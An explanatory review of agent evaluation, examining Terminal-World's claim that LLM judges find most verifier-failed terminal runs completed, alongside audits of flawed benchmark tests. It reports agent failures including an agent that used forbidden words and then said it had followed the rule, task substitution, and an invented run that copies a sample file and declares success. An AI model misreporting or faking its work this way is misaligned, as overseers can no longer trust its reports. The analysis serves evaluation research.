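# Whether failed AI agent runs are wrong throughout, and what agreement among LLM judges shows

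## Agent runs, the programs that test them and the models that judge them

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions. Each action is a command, a click or a call to another program, and the agent uses the result to choose the next one. Many agents work in a terminal, a text window for typing commands to a computer. *Terminal Agents*, a survey of the field by Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), defines a terminal agent as a system that makes progress mainly through a loop of commands and textual feedback, in an environment that the commands change. These changes persist, so a file the agent deletes early in a run is still missing later.

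Researchers usually check whether an agent succeeded by running a program that tests the end result and labels the whole run passed or failed. A failure label does not show whether the agent went wrong at every turn or only one, and sometimes does not show whether it went wrong at all. This matters because developers train new agents on the records of old runs, and because other assessments can contradict the label. In *Terminal-World*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 300 runs labeled as failed to four language models, which by majority vote judged 67.7% of them completed.

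### Steps and trajectories

A step is one action by the agent and the observation that follows it. A trajectory is the full record of a run: its messages, its commands or clicks, and what the environment returned. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) writes a trajectory as τ = (g, s₀, …, s_T₋₁, a), where g is the goal, a is the agent's final reply, and each step s consists of a thought, a tool call and an observation.

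Harbor, a framework for running agents on test tasks, stores trajectories in a standard file format. Its documentation, *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, includes a very short trajectory. A user asks for the price of Alphabet shares, the agent calls a financial search tool with the ticker GOOGL, the tool returns $185.35, and the agent reports the figure. Harbor numbers the user's message as a step, so this trajectory has three steps, but only two are agent actions, the search and the reply.

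Terminal runs are longer, averaging 13.44 steps in the trajectories that Cheng and colleagues collected. At each step their agent returns a short analysis of the situation, a plan and a list of keystrokes, and it can set a flag to declare the task complete. In one 11-step run, which they print in part, the agent must extract the names of treatments from a 15-second teaching video about adolescent depression. At step 6 the agent splits the video into 15 still images, and at step 7 it writes and runs a script that recognises the text on them. Step 8 yields a list of five lines, but one is the title of the introductory slide, not a treatment. The agent notices this at step 9, adds a keyword filter, and ends with four treatments. The run passed all six of its tests, yet step 8 could count as either a wrong step or an ordinary first draft, depending on what one means by "wrong".

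### How an execution verifier labels a run

An execution verifier is a program that tests the final state or output of a run and returns pass or fail. Terminal-Bench, a standard set of test tasks for terminal agents, has a typical setup. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), it has 89 hand-crafted tasks, each with a written instruction, a container in which the agent works, a suite of tests, and a reference solution showing one valid approach. The container, or sandbox, is an isolated computing environment with its own files and programs.

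After the agent stops, the verifier examines the state of the sandbox and produces a reward, according to Harbor's *Overview*. The sample script in Harbor's *Task Structure* runs the tests with pytest, a common Python testing tool that exits with code 0 only if every test passes. The script writes a 1 to a reward file if the exit code is 0, and a 0 otherwise. A run that passes five of six tests therefore gets the same 0 as a run that passes none.

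This is a convention, and task designers can depart from it. Harbor accepts fractional rewards, and its *Motivation & Design* describes a toolkit for partial credit. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. Its example is a customer-support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund. This agent does better than one that fails immediately, but a binary label would mark both as failures.

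Cheng and colleagues had a language model write their verifiers, with an average of 4.27 tests per task. They instructed the model to write tests that run in the agent's sandbox after it has finished and check only what it left behind, ignoring its messages and tool calls. They also required every test to fail on the untouched sandbox, so that no run could pass by doing nothing. This requirement cannot catch a test that rejects correct work, since such a test fails on the untouched sandbox too.

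One of their sample verifiers shows how specific the tests can be. The task is to merge student grades from three files. The tests check, among other things, that the output table has exactly four columns with particular names, that student 101 has an algebra score of 88.5, and that a second output file contains the keys "total_conflicts" and "conflicts". A run that computed every score correctly but called the algebra column "algebra_grade" would fail.

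### What an LLM judge gets, and what it must answer

An LLM judge is a language model that reads a trajectory and gives a verdict on it. *AJ-Bench* (2026) prints a typical prompt, which contains the task instruction and the trajectory. The judge is told to be neutral and impartial, and to give an explanation followed by TRUE if the trajectory completes the instruction or FALSE if it does not. Cheng and colleagues also gave each judge the instruction and the complete trajectory, and asked it to determine whether the agent had actually completed the task.

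Such a judge reads the agent's messages, which the verifier ignores, but it cannot open the files that the verifier checks. It therefore has direct evidence of what an output file contains only where the agent printed the file or the commands that produced it. Some researchers close part of this gap by giving the judge tools. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a judge that is itself an agent. This judge chooses a checking action, such as opening a file or probing the state of the environment, takes in the result, and repeats this until it is ready to give a verdict.

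Judges can also assess a run's outcome, its process or both. To judge the outcome, they check whether the final state is the one the task required. A flight-booking agent may say it has made a booking, but the outcome, in Anthropic's usage, is whether the reservation exists in the database. To judge the process, they check how the agent got there. In Mohammadi's example, a support agent refunds the correct amount without first making the required eligibility check. The customer receives the same refund and reply as if the agent had followed the procedure, so the outcome is right but the process is faulty. Under the AJ-Bench prompt, the judge gives a verdict on completion but is also told to consider whether the trajectory follows logical steps, so orderly work may count in favour of a run whose result is wrong.

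Process judging has no single standard for a good step. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which deals with agents that operate a desktop computer, has the judge identify which subgoal each step targets, whether that subgoal is feasible at that point, and whether the step advances or completes it. *Counsel* (2026) has the judge rate each step using only the information the agent had when it took the step. A sensible command that fails for reasons the agent could not have known might pass under *Counsel*'s procedure and count as no progress under *OSWorld-Pro*'s.

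Anthropic advises evaluators to grade what an agent produced more often than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that a test's designers did not foresee. This is reasonable advice for scoring agents, but training uses the path itself. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce recorded examples, in this case the agent's actions at each step of a trajectory. A developer must decide whether to keep trajectories labelled as failures, leave them out, or train the model to avoid them. If most of their steps are sound, the last two options discard or penalise good examples.

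### One task, four failed runs

The following example is invented. An agent starts in a folder with two files. One, orders.csv, lists a shop's orders, with a column for the list price and another for the amount the customer paid after discounts. The other, sample_output.json, shows the desired layout, a region name followed by a number, with placeholder figures. The instruction is to add up what customers actually paid for orders placed in 2025, region by region, and to write the totals to revenue.json. A good run might take these 12 steps:

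1. List the files.
2. Print the sample output and the first rows of the orders.
3. Choose the column that holds the revenue.
4. Copy the region, the date and that column into a working table.
5. Look for missing values, and find none.
6. Convert the dates from text.
7. Keep only the orders from 2025.
8. Add up the revenue for each region.
9. Compare the regional totals with the total of the whole filtered table.
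10. Write revenue.json.
11. Print the file.
12. Declare the task complete.

In **version A**, the agent takes all 12 steps correctly and its figures are right, but the run fails because the test looks for the figures under an outer key, "revenue_by_region", that appears in neither the instruction nor the sample file. A run that completes the task but is labeled a failure is a verifier false negative. Anthropic reports a similar problem from an audit of Terminal-Bench, in which an agent can fail through no fault of its own if a task asks for a script without saying where to save it and the tests assume a particular location.

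In the other three versions the test accepts the layout of the sample file, and the failure is genuine.

In **Version B**, the agent's date filter at step 7 keeps orders from 1 January up to, but not including, 31 December. This omits the last day's sales, so the totals are slightly low. The comparison at step 9 cannot reveal the error because both sides are missing the same orders. The agent did not complete the task, but only step 7 was wrong. The five steps after it were correct operations on incomplete data.

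**Version C (wrong column).** At step 3 the agent chooses the list price. It carries out the later steps carefully, the filter and sums are right, and the check at step 9 balances. But the totals are too high in every region where customers received discounts, so the agent fails the task. Again it makes one mistaken decision, but every step from 4 onwards uses the wrong figures, so counting each step that carries the error gives ten wrong steps out of 12.

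**Version D: the copied sample.** The agent spends its first nine steps listing files, printing rows, reading the sample, checking the Python version and installing a data library. At step 10 it copies sample_output.json to revenue.json, at step 11 it prints the copy, and at step 12 it declares success. Only the copying and the declaration are plainly wrong, even though the agent has done none of the required calculation.

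Cheng and colleagues describe real examples of this in their analysis of failures by one of their own trained models. In one task, the agent had to work out a piece of text from the movements recorded in a machine-control file. Instead, it searched the file for "emboss", found the label "Embossed text", and submitted that as the answer. They call this task substitution. In another run, the agent had to remove layout warnings from a document by swapping words, using only a supplied list of synonyms. It removed all the warnings with words that were not on the list, then said it had followed the rule.

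| Version | What went wrong | Task done? | Steps wrong in themselves | Steps from the first error onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The test looks for an unstated key | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| B | The date filter drops one day | No | 1 | 6 |
| C | The agent adds up list prices | No | 1 | 10 |
| D | The agent copies the sample | No | 2 | 3 |

Neither count of wrong steps measures how near the agent came to finishing. Version D has nine steps before anything goes wrong but contains no part of the answer, while Version C has only two, and replacing one column name would correct its figures. The verdict on D also depends heavily on the standard. A judge looking for errors would accept the installation of a library that the agent never uses, because it breaks nothing, and would find D mostly correct. A judge asking whether each step advanced a subgoal would find little to credit after the first few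 steps and would consider D mostly idle.

The four runs may also end with the same message, that the agent has written revenue by region to revenue.json. A judge that sees the full trajectory has more evidence, but the evidence is easier to spot in some runs than in others. The copying in D is visible at step 10. In B, the task is unfinished only because of one comparison operator in the command at step 7, and a judge that overlooks it will call B completed for the same reasons as A.

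## The Terminal-World study and its argument

Cheng and colleagues built Terminal-World to produce training data for terminal agents, and their experiment on failed runs is a short follow-up in an appendix. They had found that a model trained on passing and failed runs together did better than one trained on passing runs alone, and that training a model to avoid the failed runs did worse still. The experiment was meant to explain this. (The similarly named *TerminalWorld* (2026) is a separate work, a benchmark based on recordings of people using terminals.)

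### Making the tasks and their tests

The pipeline starts from agent skills, which are written guides to a particular kind of work. Cheng and colleagues paired each skill with a persona, a description of someone who might need that work done. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 turned the pairs into task specifications. Each specification contains an instruction for the agent, a blueprint of the environment, a list of evaluation criteria and a step-by-step guideline. Google's Gemini-3-Flash then built the environments and wrote the tests, producing 5,723 working environments from 6,884 specifications.

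In one task, an astrophysicist has a compiled program for analysing gamma-ray bursts. The agent must write a script that reads one block of memory values from the program file and saves them as JSON. To pass, the output must have exactly 1,280 entries, and the entry under the key 6295552 must be 271828. DeepSeek-V3.2 set these figures in the specification, before the program file existed. If the compiled file had a different memory layout, a correct script would produce different entries and fail. To reduce this risk, Cheng and colleagues have another agent compare each generated file with its description.

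The test writer, Gemini-3-Flash, also has access to evaluation criteria that the agent lacks. The agent gets the instruction, which is "the exact prompt the agent will see". If DeepSeek-V3.2 put a requirement in the criteria but left it out of the instruction, the agent could fail a test that it had no way to anticipate. A judge that reads only the instruction and the trajectory would not be given the requirement either.

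Requiring the tests to fail on the untouched sandbox does not catch such problems. *FACET* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later pipeline that also builds terminal tasks from skills, adds a second condition. It generates and runs a reference solution, and keeps the task only if the verifier rejects the environment's initial state and accepts its state after the solution has run. This would expose a wrong entry count in the astrophysics task, because a correct reference solution would fail too. It could still miss a test that requires one column name when the instruction allows several, since the reference solution may happen to use that name. None of the four parts of a Terminal-World specification is a solution that could be run this way.

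### Four judges and 300 failed runs

DeepSeek-V3.2 also produced the runs, and it could see the guideline as it worked. On a sample of 500 tasks, it passed 39.6% with the guideline and 27.6% without it. The full training set has about 5,700 runs, of which about 2,300 passed and roughly 3,400 failed.

Cheng and colleagues randomly sampled 300 failed runs and gave each to four judges: Gemini-3-Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Z.ai's GLM-5 and ByteDance's Doubao-2.0-Pro. Each judge based its verdict on the instruction and the complete trajectory. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

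| Judge | Judged completion rate | Runs out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 70.3% | 211 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.0% | 198 |
| GLM-5 | 63.3% | 190 |
| Doubao-2.0-Pro | 68.7% | 206 |
| Majority vote | 67.7% | 203 |

The 95% confidence interval for the majority figure is 62.2% to 72.8%. Fleiss' kappa is 0.742, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Gemini-3-Flash, the model that built the environments and their tests, had the highest acceptance rate. Its tests rejected all 300 runs, but it accepted 211 of them when it read the transcripts. Either many of its tests reject correct work, or it misses errors in the transcripts that its tests can detect in the files.

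If the majority verdicts are right and the sample is typical of the training set, DeepSeek-V3.2 completed about 4,600 of the 5,700 tasks, or roughly 80%. That would weaken Cheng and colleagues' argument that their tasks are hard, which relies on DeepSeek-V3.2 passing only 39.8% of them, close to its 38.2% on Terminal-Bench and well below its 58% to 80% on three other collections. Much of the apparent difficulty would come from tests that fail finished work. The other collections may have the same problem, so the difficulty ranking could still hold, but the 39.8% would no longer measure how hard the tasks are.

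The paper also reports verifier ratings, for which three models inspected the task files and scored how well the tests separate complete from incomplete work. Terminal-World averaged about 2.9 out of 3. GLM-5 gave its tests 3.00, although in the 300-run experiment GLM-5 judged that 63.3% of failed runs had completed the task. The scoring instructions may explain part of the contradiction, because they include a low risk of false positives (tests that pass unfinished work) as a criterion but do not mention tests that fail finished work.

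### The argument in five steps

Cheng and colleagues reason from the table to a claim about training. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. LLM judges call most verifier-failed trajectories completed.
2. The four judges agree substantially, so the finding is not an artefact of any single judge.
3. A run that is judged completed must consist mostly of correct steps, because a judge would not call a task completed if most of the intermediate steps were wrong.
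4. A failure label therefore does not mean that a run is wrong throughout. It reflects a narrow discrepancy at a small number of critical steps.
5. Penalising whole failed runs in training therefore punishes correct steps along with wrong ones, which explains why it works worse than leaving those runs out.

Cheng and colleagues measured the judged completion rate and the agreement among judges, but they assumed that the steps in a completed run are mostly correct. They give a reason for this assumption but no data. It can be false even when a judge is right about completion. For example, an agent might try eight commands based on a misreading of the task, then discover the mistake and solve the problem in three more. A judge should mark the task complete, even though most of the steps were wrong.

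The assumption can also fail because a judge is mistaken. Cheng and colleagues assume that a judge would notice many bad steps and count them against the run. But a judge that relies on the agent's final message, or on neat-looking output, could call the run completed without checking most of the steps.

The "critical steps" pose another problem. If the agent did complete the task, there may be no wrong step, and the fault may lie entirely in the test, as in version A of the revenue example. If a wrong step spoiled the result, as in version B, then the agent did not complete the task and the judges were wrong to say that it had. The account that Cheng and colleagues give fits best where a run does the substance of the task but gets a stated detail wrong, such as a required file name. They do not report how many of the 203 runs are like this.

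### A modest conclusion and a strong one

The appendix draws two conclusions that need very different amounts of evidence. The weaker one is that a failure label does not imply that a run is wrong throughout. A single failed run with some correct steps proves this, and such runs are easy to find. The agent that removed every layout warning from a document by using forbidden words broke a rule, but it also found the warnings and confirmed that they were gone. A reader can see that some of its steps were correct without a panel of judges.

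Cheng and colleagues' strong conclusion is that, in failed trajectories generally, "the vast majority of the trajectory remains semantically correct". To support it, they need the judges to be right about the 203 runs, or at least to have noticed bad steps in them, and they need the link between completion and correct steps to hold. They also need evidence about the other 97 runs, almost a third of the sample, which the majority did not call completed. They give no reason to think that those runs are mostly correct.

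Cheng and colleagues did examine some failures by hand, but these came from their own trained 32-billion-parameter model's runs on Terminal-Bench, not from this sample. Two of the four types of failure they describe involve a lot of wasted effort. In one run, the agent had to write a program to beat others in a programming game. When the system condensed the overlong record of its work, the agent lost track of what it had tried and wrote the same losing program again as a "new strategy". In another, the agent correctly recognized that its terminal was stuck waiting for input, but kept sending the same two interrupt signals until time ran out.

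Cheng and colleagues do not say how common these types are, and their runs come from a different model on different tasks. Those runs make it hard to assume that an agent's errors are normally confined to a few steps, but they are not evidence about the 300 runs.

If only the modest conclusion holds, a developer who penalises a failed run does some harm, but the harm could be small when most of the run is a loop of useless commands. If the strong conclusion holds, penalising the whole run mostly trains the model to avoid good actions.

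### What Cheng and colleagues do not report

The most important omission is human verdicts on the 300 runs. A person with access to the final sandboxes could open the output files, compare them with the instruction and decide whether the verifier's or the judges' verdict was correct. Even 50 such checks would give a rough idea of how many of the 203 runs are verifier false negatives. Without these checks, the experiment shows that the judges and the verifiers disagree, but not which are usually correct.

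The study also has no passing runs for comparison. If the same judges rated 95% of passing runs as completed, the 67.7% for failed runs would at least show that their verdicts vary with the verifier's label. If they rated only 70% as completed, their verdicts would be almost unrelated to the label.

Cheng and colleagues also do not say how they treated two-to-two ties among the four judges in the majority figure. No one labeled individual steps as right or wrong, so the experiment does not directly measure how much of a failed run is wrong, which is the subject of the strong conclusion.

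The paper also leaves out the prompt that asked the judges whether a failed run had completed its task, though its appendix prints 13 others, including those for rating the quality of tasks and environments. The wording could matter a good deal. A judge told to check every requirement in the instruction might reject a run with a misnamed column, while a judge asked whether the agent had essentially solved the problem might accept it. It would also help to know whether the judges were told that the runs had failed.

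It is also unclear whether the judges saw the guideline. In the video task described earlier, the agent mentions a ten-step checklist at the start and refers to its items as it works through them. Even a judge who hadn't seen the guideline would see an agent apparently following a sensible plan to the end, which could make the run look more complete than it was.

### The judging tasks that humans did check

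Elsewhere in the appendix, Cheng and colleagues test the same four models on other judging tasks, and there they do collect human ratings. One task was to score the quality of specifications from 0 to 5. The models averaged 4.18 on 500 specifications, and three human annotators averaged 4.14 on 200 of them. The models' scores were also fairly consistent with one another. Their intraclass correlation, which measures agreement between numerical scores, was 0.770, where 1 means that all the judges give the same score.

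The other check is closer to the 300-run experiment, because the judges had to decide whether an agent had succeeded. It used 500 questions from each of two sets of questions about data tables, DABench and TableBench, and three agents of similar size. GPT-4.1, GLM-5 and Doubao-2.0-Pro gave yes-or-no verdicts, and Fleiss' kappa among them was 0.873 on DABench and 0.881 on TableBench. Three human annotators marked 200 randomly chosen questions from each set.

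| Agent | DABench, judges' majority | DABench, humans | TableBench, judges' majority | TableBench, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.4% | 42.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-32B | 80.4% | 78.5% | 71.8% | 70.0% |
| Terminal-World-32B | 82.8% | 81.0% | 70.8% | 68.5% |

The judges clearly separate the weak agent from the two strong ones, and their totals are close to the human totals. This is good evidence that they can mark these questions. But the judges are slightly more generous than the humans in all six comparisons, by 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points. The humans marked only a subset, so the gap may partly reflect which questions they marked. If the gap is real, it matters more among failures than in the totals. On DABench the humans rejected 19% of the answers from Terminal-World-32B, so if the judges were 1.8 points too generous, they would have accepted at least 9%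 of the wrong answers.

The questions are also much easier to judge than a terminal run. The DABench questions come from *InfiAgent-DABench* (2024), and a typical answer is a single number in a fixed format, such as a mean fare rounded to two decimal places. Cheng and colleagues say that their marking follows *TaskCraft* (Shi, Cao and colleagues, 2026), whose judge compares each answer with a known correct one. The judge gives 2 points if the two mean the same thing, 1 if the answer contains the correct one plus valid extra details, and 0 if it omits or contradicts something important.

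Cheng and colleagues mention no such reference answer for the 300 failed runs. To judge the astrophysics task, a model would have to work out from the commands and their printed output whether the script read the right block of memory and whether all 1,280 values were correct. A model's high agreement with humans on the mean fare of a list of passengers is weak evidence that it can do this.

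## What a verifier's failure label establishes

When a verifier marks a run as failed, at least one of its tests did not pass. That can happen for four reasons:

- Verifier false negative: the agent completed the task, but a test rejected the result.
- Broken task: the task itself is faulty, because the instruction is impossible to carry out, the reference answer is out of date, or the environment blocks the work.
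- Genuine failure with mostly sound steps: the task was feasible and the agent did not complete it, but only a few of its steps were wrong.
- Genuine failure that went wrong early: the agent made a mistake near the start, and most of the run builds on it.

In the revenue example, version A is a verifier false negative. Version B is a real failure, but its steps are mostly sound apart from one faulty date filter. Version C went wrong early, when the agent chose the wrong column at step 3. None of the four versions involves a broken task. The task would be broken if orders.csv had no date column, because then no agent could pick out the orders from 2025.

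Version D, the copied sample, is hard to classify. Like version B, it has few plainly wrong steps, but the agent never began the calculation. The classification of version C can also change, since a developer who counts only steps that are wrong in themselves would group it with B. Anyone with access to the sandbox can usually determine whether the agent finished the task, or whether the task is possible at all, but how much of a genuinely failed run was sound depends on the standard used to judge its steps.

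Researchers also distinguish false negatives from broken tasks in different ways. In version A, an agent can follow the instruction fully and still have almost no chance of passing. Some auditors would record this as a false negative and others as a broken task, so percentages of "broken tasks" from different audits are not directly comparable.

### How a verifier comes to reject finished work

Exact matching of names and strings is the simplest cause. *SETA* (2026), a paper on building environments for terminal agents, describes a task in which the agent must write a shell script that archives a directory of projects and produces a JSON report. The instruction describes the report in ordinary language without giving key names, but the test requires four particular strings. GPT-5.4 guessed none of them in five runs.

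| Part of the report | What the test required | What the agent wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Key for the number of successes | archived_successfully | successfully_archived |
| Key for the number skipped | skipped_oversized | skipped |
| Status of an entry | ok | success, or archived |
| Name of an entry | cli-tool.zip | cli-tool |

In *SETA*, all five runs of one task failed the same two tests with identical errors, and most passed the rest. A judge with no memory of how the task was built caught the problem by comparing the five failures.

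Tests can also check for things that are not in the instruction. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks, takes its problems from bug reports in open-source Python projects and its tests from the changes that fixed those bugs. The model gets the bug report and the code but not the tests, and must pass all of the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

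In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require implementation details that a correct fix does not need. One such task is a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working fix that uses any other name fails at the import, before any test runs.

In another 18.8%, the tests cover functionality that the task description doesn't mention. For example, one task from the mathematics library sympy describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Models often fix the described bug and then fail on the other two. The remaining 5.1% have miscellaneous problems.

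These are percentages of tasks, not runs, and a flawed test may reject a run that was wrong anyway. The sample also includes only tasks that a strong model often failed, where flawed tests are likely to be more common. If the other 362 tasks had no flaws, the rate for the whole benchmark would be about 16%.

Flawed tests can make passes misleading too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning shows it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. An equally capable model without that memory would probably have failed.

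OpenAI first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after a similar audit estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. This estimate includes tasks with overly strict tests or missing requirements, but also tasks with misleading instructions or tests so weak that unfinished work passes. It is therefore not a rate of false negatives.

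A test that was sound when it was written can still give misleading failure labels if its reference answer goes out of date or the environment is faulty. A question about opening hours, for example, may have a different correct answer a year later. Software set-ups also vary. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, ran the official reference solutions for 66 Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks in their own environment, and 22 failed the official tests. Ten more produced no verdict, and one environment did not build. Zhang and colleagues attribute these problems to their set-up, not the benchmark, but an agent working in that set-up would have received the same failure labels.

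All-or-nothing scoring makes each of these problems worse, because one bad test is enough to fail a run. Suppose a task has four tests, close to Terminal-World's average of 4.27, and each wrongly rejects correct work 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, 34% of correct runs fail. But one misunderstanding often makes several tests fail at once, as in the archiving task, so the real figure for such tests would be somewhat lower.

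### An audit of 150 failed computer-use runs

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined how often failure labels are wrong for agents that operate websites and desktop programs. They collected 158 public runs that had received a score of zero, used eight to calibrate their instructions, and audited the other 150. The runs came from five benchmarks. OSWorld covers desktop tasks, WebArena and VisualWebArena use self-hosted websites, WorkArena covers office work in the business software ServiceNow, and AssistantBench asks questions about the open web.

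Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently labeled every run as a genuine failure, a false negative, a broken task or "unclear", using the agent's reasoning, its actions and the screenshots. For genuine failures, they also diagnosed the earliest decisive error. The models disagreed about the verdict or the diagnosis on 74 runs. Two groups of people then labeled those 74 runs and a sample of 30 on which the models had agreed, without seeing the models' answers or each other's. The human labels decided these 104 cases, with a majority vote where the groups disagreed. For the remaining 46 runs, Dong and colleagues kept the models' shared label.

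| Benchmark | Failed runs | Genuine failures | False negatives | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All five benchmarks | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

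Of the failure verdicts, 15.3% were wrong, with a 95% Wilson interval (a standard range of uncertainty for a proportion) of 10.4% to 22.0%. False negatives made up 10.7% of all failure verdicts, and broken tasks made up 4.7%. Even if all five unclear cases were wrong verdicts, the total would be under 19%.

The errors follow from how each benchmark checks its runs. WebArena compares answers with expected strings, and it failed an agent that had correctly listed which five of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. OSWorld inspects the final state of the machine, and its scripts marked eight valid solutions as failures. One of its tasks also requires the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery information. AssistantBench has no false negatives in the sample but five broken tasks, where agents ran into dead search engines or CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites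 use to block automated visitors.

WorkArena checks particular records and fields, and the audit found no wrong verdicts in 24 WorkArena runs. By the same Wilson method, that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%, and WebArena's 5 wrong verdicts in 23 runs are compatible with a rate of about 10% to 42%. The audit is good evidence that wrong verdicts are fairly common across these benchmarks, but its samples are too small to rank the benchmarks reliably.

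The diagnoses attribute 35.2% of the 122 genuine failures to planning errors, 13.9% to errors in carrying out a plan, such as clicking the wrong control, and 39.3% to failures to check results or respond to feedback. The rest were ambiguous or fitted none of these groups. The largest single category, at 29.5%, was repeating an action that had no effect. In one WorkArena run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen continued to show "No Results", so that run is hard to describe as mostly sound. The categories record the kind of decisive error but not the step at which it happened, so they do not show how many of the genuine failures went wrong early and how many were mostly sound.

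Dong and colleagues also measured how well their annotators agreed. Across all 150 runs, the two models agreed more on whether an agent had failed (kappa 0.71) than on why (0.41). On the 104 runs that people also reviewed, the two human groups reached 0.59 on verdicts, while pairs of one human group and one model reached only 0.19 to 0.32. Those runs include every disagreement between the models, so agreement on an ordinary sample would probably be higher. The four annotators also differed on how many of the 104 verdicts were wrong, with estimates of 7.7% from Claude, 13.5% from GPT-5.5 and one human group, and 20.2% from the other human group.

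The models were also more inclined to accept the failure label when they had less evidence. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts and Claude changed 13. GPT-5.5 found 8 false negatives instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10.

With full evidence, GPT-5.5 judged that 9% of the failed runs had completed the task and Claude judged that 7% had, far below the 63% to 70% for the four judges in Terminal-World. So language models do not judge most failed runs completed in every setting. The tasks, the tests, the choice of judges and the question put to them could all contribute to the gap. Dong and colleagues' annotators were told that each run had a failing score and had to explain it, which may have made them less likely to judge a run completed than judges who only decide whether an agent finished.

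### Judges that excuse the agent

A coding agent can fail through its own fault or because of a defect in the task, such as an ambiguous instruction, an unreliable test or a broken environment. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Hu, Shukla and Huang) presents AutoTriage, a system that decides which of these caused a failure. Human annotators who made this judgment on a software engineering benchmark agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.929. Another version of the abstract reports a kappa above 0.84 on 158 cases from two benchmarks, and a significant difference between the benchmarks in the share of defective tasks.

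AutoTriage gives the judge a sandbox where it can run code and tests. Hu and colleagues compared three models at three levels of access: the text alone, read-only access to files, and the full sandbox. The best combination, GPT-5.2 Codex with the full sandbox, reached a kappa of 0.833 with the human labels. The benefit of running code depended on the model.

The weaker models attributed failures to the task too often. They tended to produce a plausible defense of the agent instead of finding the cause of the failure. In the revenue example, such a judge might excuse version C because "revenue" can mean list price, although the instruction specifies the amount customers paid.

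This is a serious concern for the Terminal-World result, because a judge with that bias would call many genuine failures completed. Terminal-World's four judges worked from the instruction and the transcript, which is close to AutoTriage's text-only condition. Hu and colleagues did not test those four models on those runs, so their finding could explain the 67.7% but does not measure the error in it.

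### Could Terminal-World's verifiers reject half of all finished runs?

Dong and colleagues found that 10.7% of failed runs were false negatives, and Terminal-World's judges put the share at 67.7%. Both figures could be right, because the share depends on how often the agent succeeds as well as on the quality of the verifier.

If a verifier rejects one in five finished runs and never passes an unfinished one, the share of its failure labels that are wrong depends on how many tasks the agent finishes. When an agent finishes 20 tasks out of 100, the verifier fails 4 finished runs and the 80 unfinished ones, so about 5% of the failures are false negatives. When a better agent finishes 80, the verifier fails 16 finished runs and the 20 unfinished ones, and the share rises to about 44%.

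If the judges' verdicts in Terminal-World are right, the agent completed about 81 of every 100 tasks. The verifiers passed only 39.8, so they would have rejected about 41 of the 81 completed runs, or 51%.

The calculation assumes that the judges' majority was right, that the 300 sampled runs are typical of all the failures, and that every passing run completed its task. The second assumption is reasonable because the sampling was random. The third makes little difference: if a tenth of the passing runs had not completed their tasks, the verifiers would have rejected 53% of the completed runs instead of 51%. The result depends almost entirely on whether the judges were right and whether their definition of "completed" matches the one used in the tests.

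Other studies have also found that verifiers written by language models can reject a large share of correct work, sometimes about half. Zhang and colleagues had models write verifiers from a task and its starting files, then tested the verifiers on solutions known to be correct or incorrect. On 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, the verifiers from their own system, which they designed to be reliable, accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. *VerifierBench* (2026) ran a similar test with 1,566 correct cases. Verifiers written by GPT-6 Astra rejected 545 of them, and verifiers written by Kimi K3 rejected 354 and returned no verdict on 143. Some verifiers rejected every case for their task, whether correct or incorrect.

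In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), language models wrote extra tests to close loopholes in coding tasks. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on a fix known to be correct, 65 failed it. Each of the six faulty tests examined more closely had an ordinary bug, such as a wrong import path or a check that expected the opposite of the documented behavior.

Verifiers written by people seem to err in the opposite direction, by accepting wrong solutions. Zhang and colleagues tested the official verifiers for 146 customer-service tasks in τ²-bench on slightly altered solutions. None rejected a correct solution with a harmless addition. But on 33 tasks the verifier accepted at least one solution with a missing step or a wrong detail, and on 23 others an agent could get full marks by doing nothing. The official checks that Dong and colleagues audited may therefore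 produce fewer false negatives than Terminal-World's automatically written ones.

The table below applies several error rates to Terminal-World's pass rate of 39.8%. The rates from *VerifierBench* leave out cases without a verdict.

| Completed runs that the verifier rejects | Basis for the rate | Share of all runs completed | Share of failed runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | False negatives at the rate Dong and colleagues found | 46% | 11% |
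| 25% | Kimi K3 in *VerifierBench* | 53% | 22% |
| 35% | GPT-6 Astra in *VerifierBench* | 61% | 36% |
| 51% | Terminal-World's judges | 81% | 68% |
| 55% | Reference solutions that Zhang and colleagues' verifiers did not accept | 88% | 81% |

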